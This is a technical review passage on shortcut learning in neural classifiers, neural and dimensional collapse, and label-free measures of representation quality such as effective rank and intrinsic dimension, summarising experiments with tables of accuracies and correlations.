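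Even an ideal classifier relies partly on a shortcut that carries information about the label, so Hermann and colleagues measured only the excess. They tested each trained network on 900 items spaced along a regular grid of the two hidden numbers. A network's reliance is how much more its answers agree with the shortcut's sign than with the core feature's sign. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

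When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias increased with network depth and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This preference for larger shapes may be one reason backgrounds so often become shortcuts.

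Linear models showed relatively little bias. A linear model can offset any scaling of a feature by changing its weight, as in the earlier examples with the matrix Q, so availability affects how fast it learns more than what it finally learns. The slow start in the cow example therefore explains only part of the preference for shortcuts, and something else must sustain that preference in nonlinear networks.

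Hermann and colleagues studied this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, the learned function is equally sensitive to the scaling of both features. In a ReLU network, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. High availability can therefore make up for low predictivity. The derivation approximates the ReLU network and assumes little variation within each class. It shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

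The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity was 0.99 and the background's varied. The networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Removing colour from the background, or covering parts of it, made the networks more accurate on birds in the wrong setting.

A shortcut's availability is not always independent of its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from a trained model's behaviour and found that it increased with this correlation.

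### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can block the learning of a harder feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

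The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and both layers train together on fresh examples at every step. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR without a shortcut from a number of examples only slightly larger than d. LaBonte and Muthukumar followed the same training process with the shortcut present and found three phases:

1. **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
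2. **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but they get a much smaller head start, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on almost every input is simply the third number.
3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training time. The shortcut gives ordinary examples a large positive margin γ, and their influence shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). The growth of the XOR weights shrinks by the same factor, so the shortcut now holds the other feature back.

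Suppose the network trains for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR alone. As d increases, its accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it disagrees.

The proof assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough hidden layer and large batches. Its most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If λ is larger, the shortcut stops growing and the suppression stops getting stronger when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the expression that gave 2.94 for the cows and camels.

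When λ stays constant, the network may still learn XOR later. In simulations with 100-dimensional inputs and large enough λ, several neurons learned the XOR feature around step 500. The network then had two separate groups of neurons, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, which it never fully unlearned. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified single neuron, in which the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so learning XOR takes roughly three times as long with 1%.

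The theorem covers one simple network and one pair of features. The network also trains on new data in every batch, so it cannot memorise exceptions the way an image classifier can.

### Retraining only the head

A network can rely on a shortcut because its encoder failed to learn the core feature or because its head gives that feature too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze the encoder, and replaced the head with a new linear one. They trained the new head on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every combination of class and confounder.

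The experiments used two image datasets and two text datasets. The image tasks were to recognise waterbirds and blond hair, and the text tasks were to recognise the logical relation between two sentences and toxic comments.

| Dataset | Confounder | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
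| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets without any change to the encoder. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut usually predicts the correct label in that data.

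These encoders all started from pretrained weights, so their core features may have come from pretraining. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining. Each of their images had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new head on the frozen encoder could still classify the lower picture accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did much worse if the picture was a photograph of a car or truck. When the two agreed in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the new head did well on those photographs too.

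*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to networks trained with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new heads, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. Group DRO had mainly improved how the head weighted features, and its encoder was no better than the ordinary one.

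Their results also make Waterbirds weaker evidence about what encoders learn when a shortcut is present. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new head before its encoder had trained on any Waterbirds images. Training the encoder on those images raised this only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights did much worse. On the other datasets, training the encoder on the task made a bigger difference.

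Some researchers reported that a new head helped even when its data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the training examples had collapsed onto their class averages, but found no strong evidence of this within normal training times. When they varied the balance of the groups in both stages of training, a new head brought clear gains only if its data were better balanced than the encoder's. The earlier gains came mostly from steps that had indirectly improved the balance, such as giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong.

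The new head therefore succeeds because it learns from balanced data which feature to use. It can only use features the encoder provides, so its success is still evidence that the encoder represents the core feature.

Higher worst-group accuracy after fitting a new classifier head is not evidence that the shortcut has gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They added patches to malignant test images to create the missing group. A new head raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 37% to 71%, but average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%.

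Le and colleagues also measured, for each neuron in the last layer, how much of the image region that activated it lay on the patch. The average overlap was 0.40 for the original network and 0.39 for the neurons that the new head used. The new head combined neurons better, but many of them still responded to the patch. When the researchers removed patch-encoding connections throughout the network, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, evidently because some of those connections also carried information about the lesion.

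### Exchanging encoders and heads

Training a new head shows what an encoder still contains, but not how the shortcut came to dominate. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some parts of a network on balanced images and other parts of the same network on skewed images, in which the shortcut was almost always right. They trained all the parts at the same time, so each could adapt to the others.

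Their averages for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds give these approximate error rates on balanced test images:

| Encoder's training data | Head's training data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 2.1% |
| Balanced | Skewed | 2.2% |
| Skewed | Balanced | 7.4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

Using balanced data only for the head removes about two-thirds of the extra error, which agrees with the results on head retraining. Using it only for the encoder removes almost all of the extra error, so a head trained on skewed data does little harm if the encoder has not made the background prominent. Both parts therefore contribute to the shortcut, because the encoder makes it easy to use and the head then gives it too much weight.

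The pattern was similar across four network designs and three image datasets. Training the head on balanced data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error when the shortcut was right in nearly all the skewed images. No single block of layers in the encoder accounted for the problem. The layers that mattered most depended on the type of shortcut. Small digits in the corner of an image had their effect in earlier layers than a correlation between gender and hair colour.

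Sound classifiers can also pick up a shortcut in their early layers. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested classifiers on recordings with familiar and unfamiliar combinations of sound and background. Accuracy already differed between the two when classification used only the output of the first convolutional stage, and the gap grew to about ten percentage points at the final representation.

### What a low score can hide

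A classifier can score well on a poor representation, as the four-item example showed, and it can score badly on a shifted test even when its representation is usable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on stacked images, some with clothing in the lower half and others with vehicles there. Both kinds of network scored 0% on their worst group, so the shifted test alone could not distinguish their encoders. However, a new head could recover the clothing accurately, while it recovered the vehicles much less well.

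Two figures for a shifted test are therefore useful, one with the original head and one with a new head trained on balanced data. If only the second is high, the encoder contains the core feature, and a new head may be enough to fix the classifier. If both are low, the encoder probably needs more training or different data, although a linear head can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. For a pretrained encoder, a third useful figure is how well a new head does before the encoder is trained on the task. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured 88.2% at that stage and 92.9% after training on the skewed data. Without the first figure, the second would seem to be much stronger evidence of what the encoder had learned from that data.

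## Collapsed representations that still classify well

When an encoder removes differences between inputs, a new head trained on its output cannot recover them. Researchers call this loss "collapse", but they use the word for three different things, only one of which always ruins accuracy.

### Three kinds of collapse

| Kind | What happens to the representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | Every input has the same representation | Falls to chance |
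| Dimensional collapse | The points vary in only some of the available directions | High if those directions separate the classes |
| Neural collapse | Each class shrinks to its mean, and the means spread out symmetrically | Can be perfect |

(Model collapse is something else again. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as a failure of generative models caused by feedback from their own output.)

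Complete collapse is rare in ordinary classifiers because the labels are fixed and a constant output gives a high loss. It is a risk when the network also learns the targets it has to match. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained one encoder for images and another for class labels, minimising the distance between the encodings of each image and its label. Mapping everything to one point makes this loss zero. On two standard image datasets, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, even though the loss kept falling. With N equally common classes, complete collapse reduces accuracy to 1/N, and merging just two classes lowers it by about 1/N. This kind of collapse can therefore be detected from accuracy but not from the training loss.

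Dimensional collapse is harder to notice than complete collapse. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, studied SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images by pulling together the representations of two altered versions of the same image and pushing apart those of different images. The pushing prevents complete collapse, but the network's output still barely varied along some of its 128 directions. They found two causes in simplified linear networks. If the alterations change a feature more than it varies between images, training shrinks that feature's weights. In networks with more than one layer, weak directions also grow more slowly than strong ones, so they stay weak.

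A classifier's representation can lose many directions without changing its predictions, because the predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. For C classes, those differences depend on at most C − 1 directions. A ResNet-50 with ten classes could therefore lose all but nine of its 2,048 directions and still make the same predictions. Measures such as effective rank, which count the directions in use, can detect the loss.

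### The definition of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets. They continued training long after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly, and four changes occurred together:

1. The representations of each class moved towards their class mean.
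2. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them that were as wide as possible.
3. The head's weights for each class lined up with the mean of that class.
4. The head's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

To measure the first change, write h for an item's representation, μ_c for the mean of its class and μ_G for the overall mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all items. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes. Within-class variability is then

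Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks the pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse usually does not exist, because C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. The measure falls to zero as each class shrinks to its mean.

The angles follow from a short calculation. Measured from the overall mean, the class means of a balanced dataset add up to zero. Suppose we scale them all to length 1 and each pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

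c = −1/(C − 1).

With two classes, the class means therefore point in opposite directions. With three classes, they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten, about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, the angle is barely more than 90 degrees.

Collapse can continue after the training error reaches zero because even confidently classified examples still slightly influence the weights. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for networks trained with a penalty on large weights approach perfect collapse as depth increases. The theorem assumes balanced classes and does not show that training finds these solutions, but collapse also increased with depth in the paper's experiments.

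Papyan and colleagues regarded neural collapse as beneficial. Test accuracy rose between zero training error and the end of training in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset. But the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, and one network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. The networks had also trained for longer by the end, so these results do not show that collapse caused the gains.

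### Perfect accuracy without differences inside a class

In the earlier example with four items, the class is the sign of x₁. Suppose x₁ separates cows from camels and x₂ separates adults from young animals. The head only has to identify the species, so collapse can remove the information about age.

The table compares four representations of these items. The last column gives the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance, a simpler measure that Súkeník and colleagues use.

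| Representation | Accuracy on species | Best new linear head for age | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂) | 100% | 100% | 12.5 | 26 |
| (x₁, 0.1x₂) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.01 |
| (x₁, 0) | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the fully collapsed case, in which a calf and a bull have the same representation. In the third row, age differences are a tenth of their original size, but a new head can recover them by using larger weights.

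In the first row, the standard measure is already zero even though adults and young are as far apart as cows and camels. The pseudo-inverse counts only variation in directions where the class means differ, and age varies in another direction. The measure can therefore be low even when differences within each class are large, so the variance ratio is worth reporting as well.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

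In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated Papyan and colleagues' measurements on both training and test images. The variance ratio usually became very small on the training images, but on the test images it stayed well above zero for every combination of network and dataset. When they trained a ResNet-18 on more images, collapse became weaker on the training set and stronger on the test set.

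Galanti and colleagues reported in 2021 that collapse extends to new data. Their disagreement with Hui and colleagues is partly about definitions. Hui and colleagues require test images to fall exactly onto a few points after enough training, whatever the size of the training set, so a gradual fall in test variance as the training set grows does not count.

Collapse and accuracy need not go together. Extra layers can replace any classifier's representation with a code for the label it chose. The new representation is completely collapsed, even on test data, but every answer is unchanged. A network could also collapse perfectly on its training data and still give random answers on new data.

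Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and its representation collapses completely on test data, so that every image falls onto one of two points. A new head could then identify at most one kind in each group, so its accuracy on the original ten could not exceed 20%.

Real networks keep more than that, but Hui and colleagues still found that more collapsed networks ended up less accurate when trained further on a more detailed task. They trained one network to separate odd from even digits and another to separate animals from vehicles, saved copies at different stages of training, and trained each copy further on the individual digits or kinds of object. The more collapsed copies had also been through more training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

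### Losses that raise accuracy and lower transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provide stronger evidence because they varied the loss function. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance overall).

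Full collapse would give an R² of 1. The researchers then froze each network and trained new classifiers on its representation for eight other image datasets. The table includes results for five of the losses on a dataset of car models.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Cars, linear head | Cars, k-NN | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 28.9% | 91.3% |
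| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 26.7% | 91.8% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 22.4% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 19.0% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 9.1% | 91.4% |

Of the nine losses compared, softmax cross-entropy, the usual choice, had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but produced the best frozen representation for recognising cars. Cosine softmax was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on cars. Losses that separated the classes more tended to transfer worse, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average transfer accuracy.

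Switching losses changes many things at once, so Kornblith and colleagues also kept cosine softmax and varied only its temperature, a number that scales the class scores. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but R² rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

The differences on cars almost vanished when the researchers retrained the whole network, as the last column shows. The loss functions had mainly changed the last third of the network, which retraining can easily alter. Averaged over all eight datasets, the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 percentage points after this retraining, although cosine softmax was still 1.1 points behind.

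Strong separation can even help when the new task uses the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new ImageNet heads on only 40,000 images, the more separated representations did better. Separation also hurt transfer less on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. The more separated representations appear to be specialised for the training classes.

### Controlling collapse in different layers

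Collapse may also help a classifier recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. If familiar images form tight clusters, unfamiliar ones are more likely to fall outside them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) controlled collapse separately in different parts of a network to try to get this benefit without losing transfer accuracy.

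They discouraged collapse in the encoder with an extra loss term,

−(1/N) Σ log(distance from item n to its nearest neighbour in the batch),

where the sum runs over the N items in a training batch and every representation has length 1. The term becomes very large if two items nearly coincide. Between the encoder and the head they placed a projector, two further layers with fixed weights in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse.

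They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the frozen representation. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. These are the results for VGG17, an image network:

| Representation | Within-class variability | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images accepted |
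|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Modified network, encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Modified network, projector | 0.393 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The less collapsed encoder was better for transfer, while the more collapsed projector detected unfamiliar images better. Error on the original 100 classes hardly changed, from 12.2% for the ordinary network to 12.6% for the modified one. Detection was still unreliable, because the projector accepted nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

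Other results make the role of collapse less certain. Harun and colleagues also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations between layers, with another method. When they kept batch normalisation, the modified network's transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. Much of the gain therefore depended on the normalisation, although replacing batch normalisation also reduced collapse. In a small vision transformer, the modified network detected unfamiliar images better than the ordinary one even though its projector was slightly less collapsed.

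### Structure that remains inside a collapsed class

Even when within-class variability is low, the remaining variation may not be noise. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, giving airplanes and dogs one label, for example, and cats and ships another. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels showed the usual signs of neural collapse.

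The researchers then tried to recover the original classes without using their labels. They reduced the representations within each pair to two dimensions, divided them into two clusters, and used the clusters as labels to train a new linear head on the full representation. On test images, this head identified the original ten classes with about 93% accuracy, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If each pair had collapsed completely, the maximum accuracy would have been 50%.

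The network had therefore preserved the difference between airplanes and dogs at a small scale, much like age in the representation (x₁, 0.1x₂). The two classes in a pair still formed visible clusters after 1,000 passes through the training data. During training, the ten original classes became distinct first, and the five labels shaped the representation later.

The recovery relied partly on the researchers knowing that each pair contained two classes and matching the clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. They did not find the same structure in VGG networks, and its strength in other networks depended on the training settings.

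Whether merged classes stayed separate also depended on how different they were. Yang and colleagues trained another network on CIFAR-100, using the dataset's official groups of similar classes as labels. Buses and trains remained separate from bicycles, but bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters. This may help explain why Hui and colleagues found more harm, since they had grouped animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. Training may be most likely to lose the fine differences that a specialised later task would need.

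### Collapse when the data contain a shortcut

*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a network relying on a shortcut had a less collapsed representation than one trained on ordinary images. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the training images in each class had a type of corruption associated with that class. With ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the measures of neural collapse, which are zero at full collapse, approached zero. With the shortcut, they fell quickly for about 60 passes through the data, while the network learned to use the corruption, and then stopped falling.

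The network eventually fitted the exceptions as well, but it still did badly on new images that lacked the usual corruption. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the exceptions, and that their misplaced representations kept each class from collapsing.

Exceptions to a shortcut can raise the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. Suppose the label is x₁, the shortcut x₂ agrees with it in 95% of items, and the representation contains only x₂. In the positive class, x₂ is 1 for 95% of items and −1 for the other 5%, so the class mean is 0.9 and the within-class variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The between-class variance is 0.81, so the ratio is about 0.23. If the representation contained only x₁, the ratio would be zero.

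If there are no exceptions, the ratio is zero for both representations. Wang and colleagues likewise expect full collapse when the shortcut holds for every training image. Strong collapse can therefore occur with either a correct rule or a perfect shortcut. Weak collapse could also result from mislabelled images or too little training.

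## Measuring spread and dimension without labels

Researchers can check an encoder for collapse without labels by measuring how its representations spread out. This is especially useful in self-supervised learning, where the training data is unlabelled and the loss can be a poor guide to quality. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on tabular data in which networks with an average final loss of 0.000 had an average accuracy of only 28.2%. A modified version had a higher loss, 0.457, but was more accurate, at 43.3%. Effective rank, the most common label-free measure, was higher for the more accurate version, at 12.5 compared with 4.2.

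Most of these measures start from a table X with a row for each of the N items and a column for each of the d numbers in the representation. The singular values of X, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure the spread of the points along successive perpendicular directions. If each column has an average of zero, the squared singular values are proportional to the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along those directions. The list of singular values or variances is called the spectrum.

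### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of X counts the singular values that are not zero, so a direction with almost no variation counts as much as any other. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, gives weak directions less weight. It divides each singular value by their total, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

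If four singular values are equal, each share is 0.25. The entropy is 4 × 0.347 = 1.386, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 4.0. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and the effective rank is 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between self-supervised encoders. They argue from Cover's theorem that a linear head can separate more labellings of a set of points when the points use more directions. They trained 110 models with five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Within a method, accuracy generally rose with effective rank, with exceptions such as a dataset of car models on which one method's highest-rank encoder was not its most accurate. They therefore treat high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance,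 and advise against using it to compare different methods.

They also measured it on the output of the projector, a small network between the encoder and the loss during training. Developers usually discard the projector afterwards, so people who download a public model have to measure the encoder's output instead.

Published values of effective rank are not always comparable. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) reports 38.2 for an ordinary supervised network and 86.4 for its own method, but it calculates the shares from variances instead of singular values. Variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the dominant directions count for more. In the second example above, using variances lowers the effective rank from 1.18 to 1.003.

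### Other measures of the spectrum

Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction. It equals the quantity He and Ozay call NE Sum when the columns of X have a mean of zero. The condition number, κ, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. When it is low, small changes in the data have little effect on a linear model fitted to the representation.

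| Measure | Formula | Four equal singular values | Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 4.0 | 1.18 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 4.0 | 1.0003 |
| Condition number | σ₁ / σₙ | 1 | 97 |

The three measures respond to different changes. Suppose a representation has 100 equal singular values and one of them doubles. Effective rank falls only from 100 to 99.6, but stable rank falls from 100 to 25.75 because it depends heavily on the largest singular value. The condition number rises from 1 to 2. It depends only on the largest and smallest singular values, and the smallest may be mostly noise.

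The fourth spectral measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variances decline. It assumes that they follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

and estimates α as the downward slope of a straight line through the spectrum on logarithmic axes. If α is 0, all directions have equal variance. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. Agrawal and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2022, argued that values near 1 indicate good representations. However, real spectra are often not straight lines on these axes, so the estimate depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to.

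All these measures also need enough items to be accurate. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) compared estimates from samples of the ImageNet training set with the values for the full set. Effective rank and stable rank came within about 10% of the full-set values with 8,192 images, while α-ReQ and the condition number needed 32,768.

### Self-clustering and intrinsic dimension

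Tsitsulin and colleagues also introduced a self-clustering score, which compares the angles between items with those of points spread evenly over a sphere. The method first scales every representation to length 1. If m is the average squared cosine over all pairs of different items, the score simplifies to

self-clustering = (m − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

Evenly spread points have an average squared cosine of about 1/d, so they score close to 0. If all the points coincide, the score is 1. The published formula omits a square that it needs for its stated maximum to be correct.

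But classes can be separable even when the score is 1. Squaring removes the sign of the cosine, so two classes at exactly opposite points also score 1, although a linear head can separate them perfectly. The score is also close to 1 if all the representations share one large component, even when the smaller differences between them are enough to classify every item.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers it takes to describe a position within the cloud of points. Points spaced around a circle have an effective rank of 2, because a circle extends in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point. A curve that winds through many more directions can have a much higher effective rank, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

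The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only each item's two nearest neighbours. Let μᵢ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly around an item in D dimensions, the number within a given distance grows as the Dth power of that distance. The probability that μᵢ exceeds some value t is then t^(−D), and the value of D that best fits all N items is

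D = N / Σ log μᵢ.

The estimated intrinsic dimension is 1.4 if every item's second-nearest neighbour is twice as far away as its nearest, and 10.5 if it is only 10% farther away. Low values are supposed to be good, since Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last hidden layer were more accurate on new data.

TwoNN's even-spacing assumption only has to hold locally, so the method can handle curved shapes. Noise is a bigger problem, because it raises the estimate when the distance between neighbours is similar to the size of the noise, as Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. TwoNN addresses this by discarding some items so that the remaining neighbours are farther apart. Gride, an alternative Doimo describes, keeps all the items and uses more distant neighbours. In a test on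 a noisy two-dimensional cloud in three-dimensional space, Gride approached the true value faster and gave steadier estimates.

TwoNN also tends to underestimate the dimension somewhat when the true value is above 20. And because it uses only ratios of distances, it can miss neural collapse. If a class shrinks towards its mean without changing shape, its intrinsic dimension stays the same.

### A comparison of 260 models

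Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested how well these measures predict accuracy, using 260 trained vision models and six datasets. Of the models, 209 had learned from labels, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined the two. The datasets covered general objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), dishes (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102), scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

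For each model and dataset, the researchers computed the measures on the encoder's output and tested the same output with a linear classifier and a k-NN classifier (k = 1). The table shows rank correlations between each measure and accuracy, first for the linear classifier and then for k-NN. Values marked † are not statistically significant. Self-clustering and intrinsic dimension are expected to correlate negatively with accuracy.

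| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.09† / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Stable rank | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.10† / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.54 | −0.26 / 0.03† |
| Condition number | 0.33 / 0.04† | 0.16† / −0.03† | 0.27 / 0.02† | 0.15† / 0.19 | 0.37 / 0.04† | 0.55 / 0.33 |
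| Self-clustering | −0.18† / −0.53 | −0.09† / −0.44 | −0.30 / −0.58 | −0.26 / −0.55 | −0.27 / −0.60 | 0.09† / −0.36 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 / −0.55 | −0.63 / −0.67 | −0.37 / −0.37 | −0.76 / −0.69 | −0.18 / −0.21 | −0.21 / −0.25 |

Only intrinsic dimension correlated significantly in the expected direction on every dataset with both tests. Its correlations were strong for general objects and flowers but weak for scenes and satellite images. Model size explained part of the relationship. After Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation shrank from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on Places-365. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because most of the models were trained on ImageNet.

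The condition number correlated positively with linear accuracy on four datasets. When k-NN replaced the linear classifier, the correlation disappeared on three of them and fell from 0.55 to 0.33 on EuroSAT. The researchers conclude that most of the original correlation came from the least-squares method used to fit the linear classifier, which is sensitive to conditioning. That does not fully explain the result, because representations with worse conditioning had higher accuracy. Wider representations may have had both higher condition numbers and higher accuracy.

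α-ReQ also did badly. Among models with α below 1, accuracy should have increased as α approached 1, but on CIFAR-100 the correlation between the two was −0.54. The choice of fitting range could even reverse the result. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy was 0.32 with one range and −0.29 with another.

The pooled results hide large differences between types of model. For the linear classifier, the next table shows how many of the six datasets had a significant correlation in the expected direction, with the range of those correlations in brackets. ConvNeXt, RegNet and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

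| Models | Effective rank | Stable rank | Self-clustering | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (52) | 6 (0.36 to 0.82) | 2 (0.68 to 0.80) | 2 (−0.31 to −0.62) | 5 (−0.44 to −0.95) |
| RegNet (63) | 6 (0.70 to 0.94) | 5 (0.36 to 0.60) | 3 (−0.28 to −0.57) | 4 (−0.26 to −0.64) |
| ResNet (64) | 6 (0.55 to 0.84) | 4 (0.30 to 0.62) | 5 (−0.51 to −0.76) | 2 (−0.45 to −0.62) |
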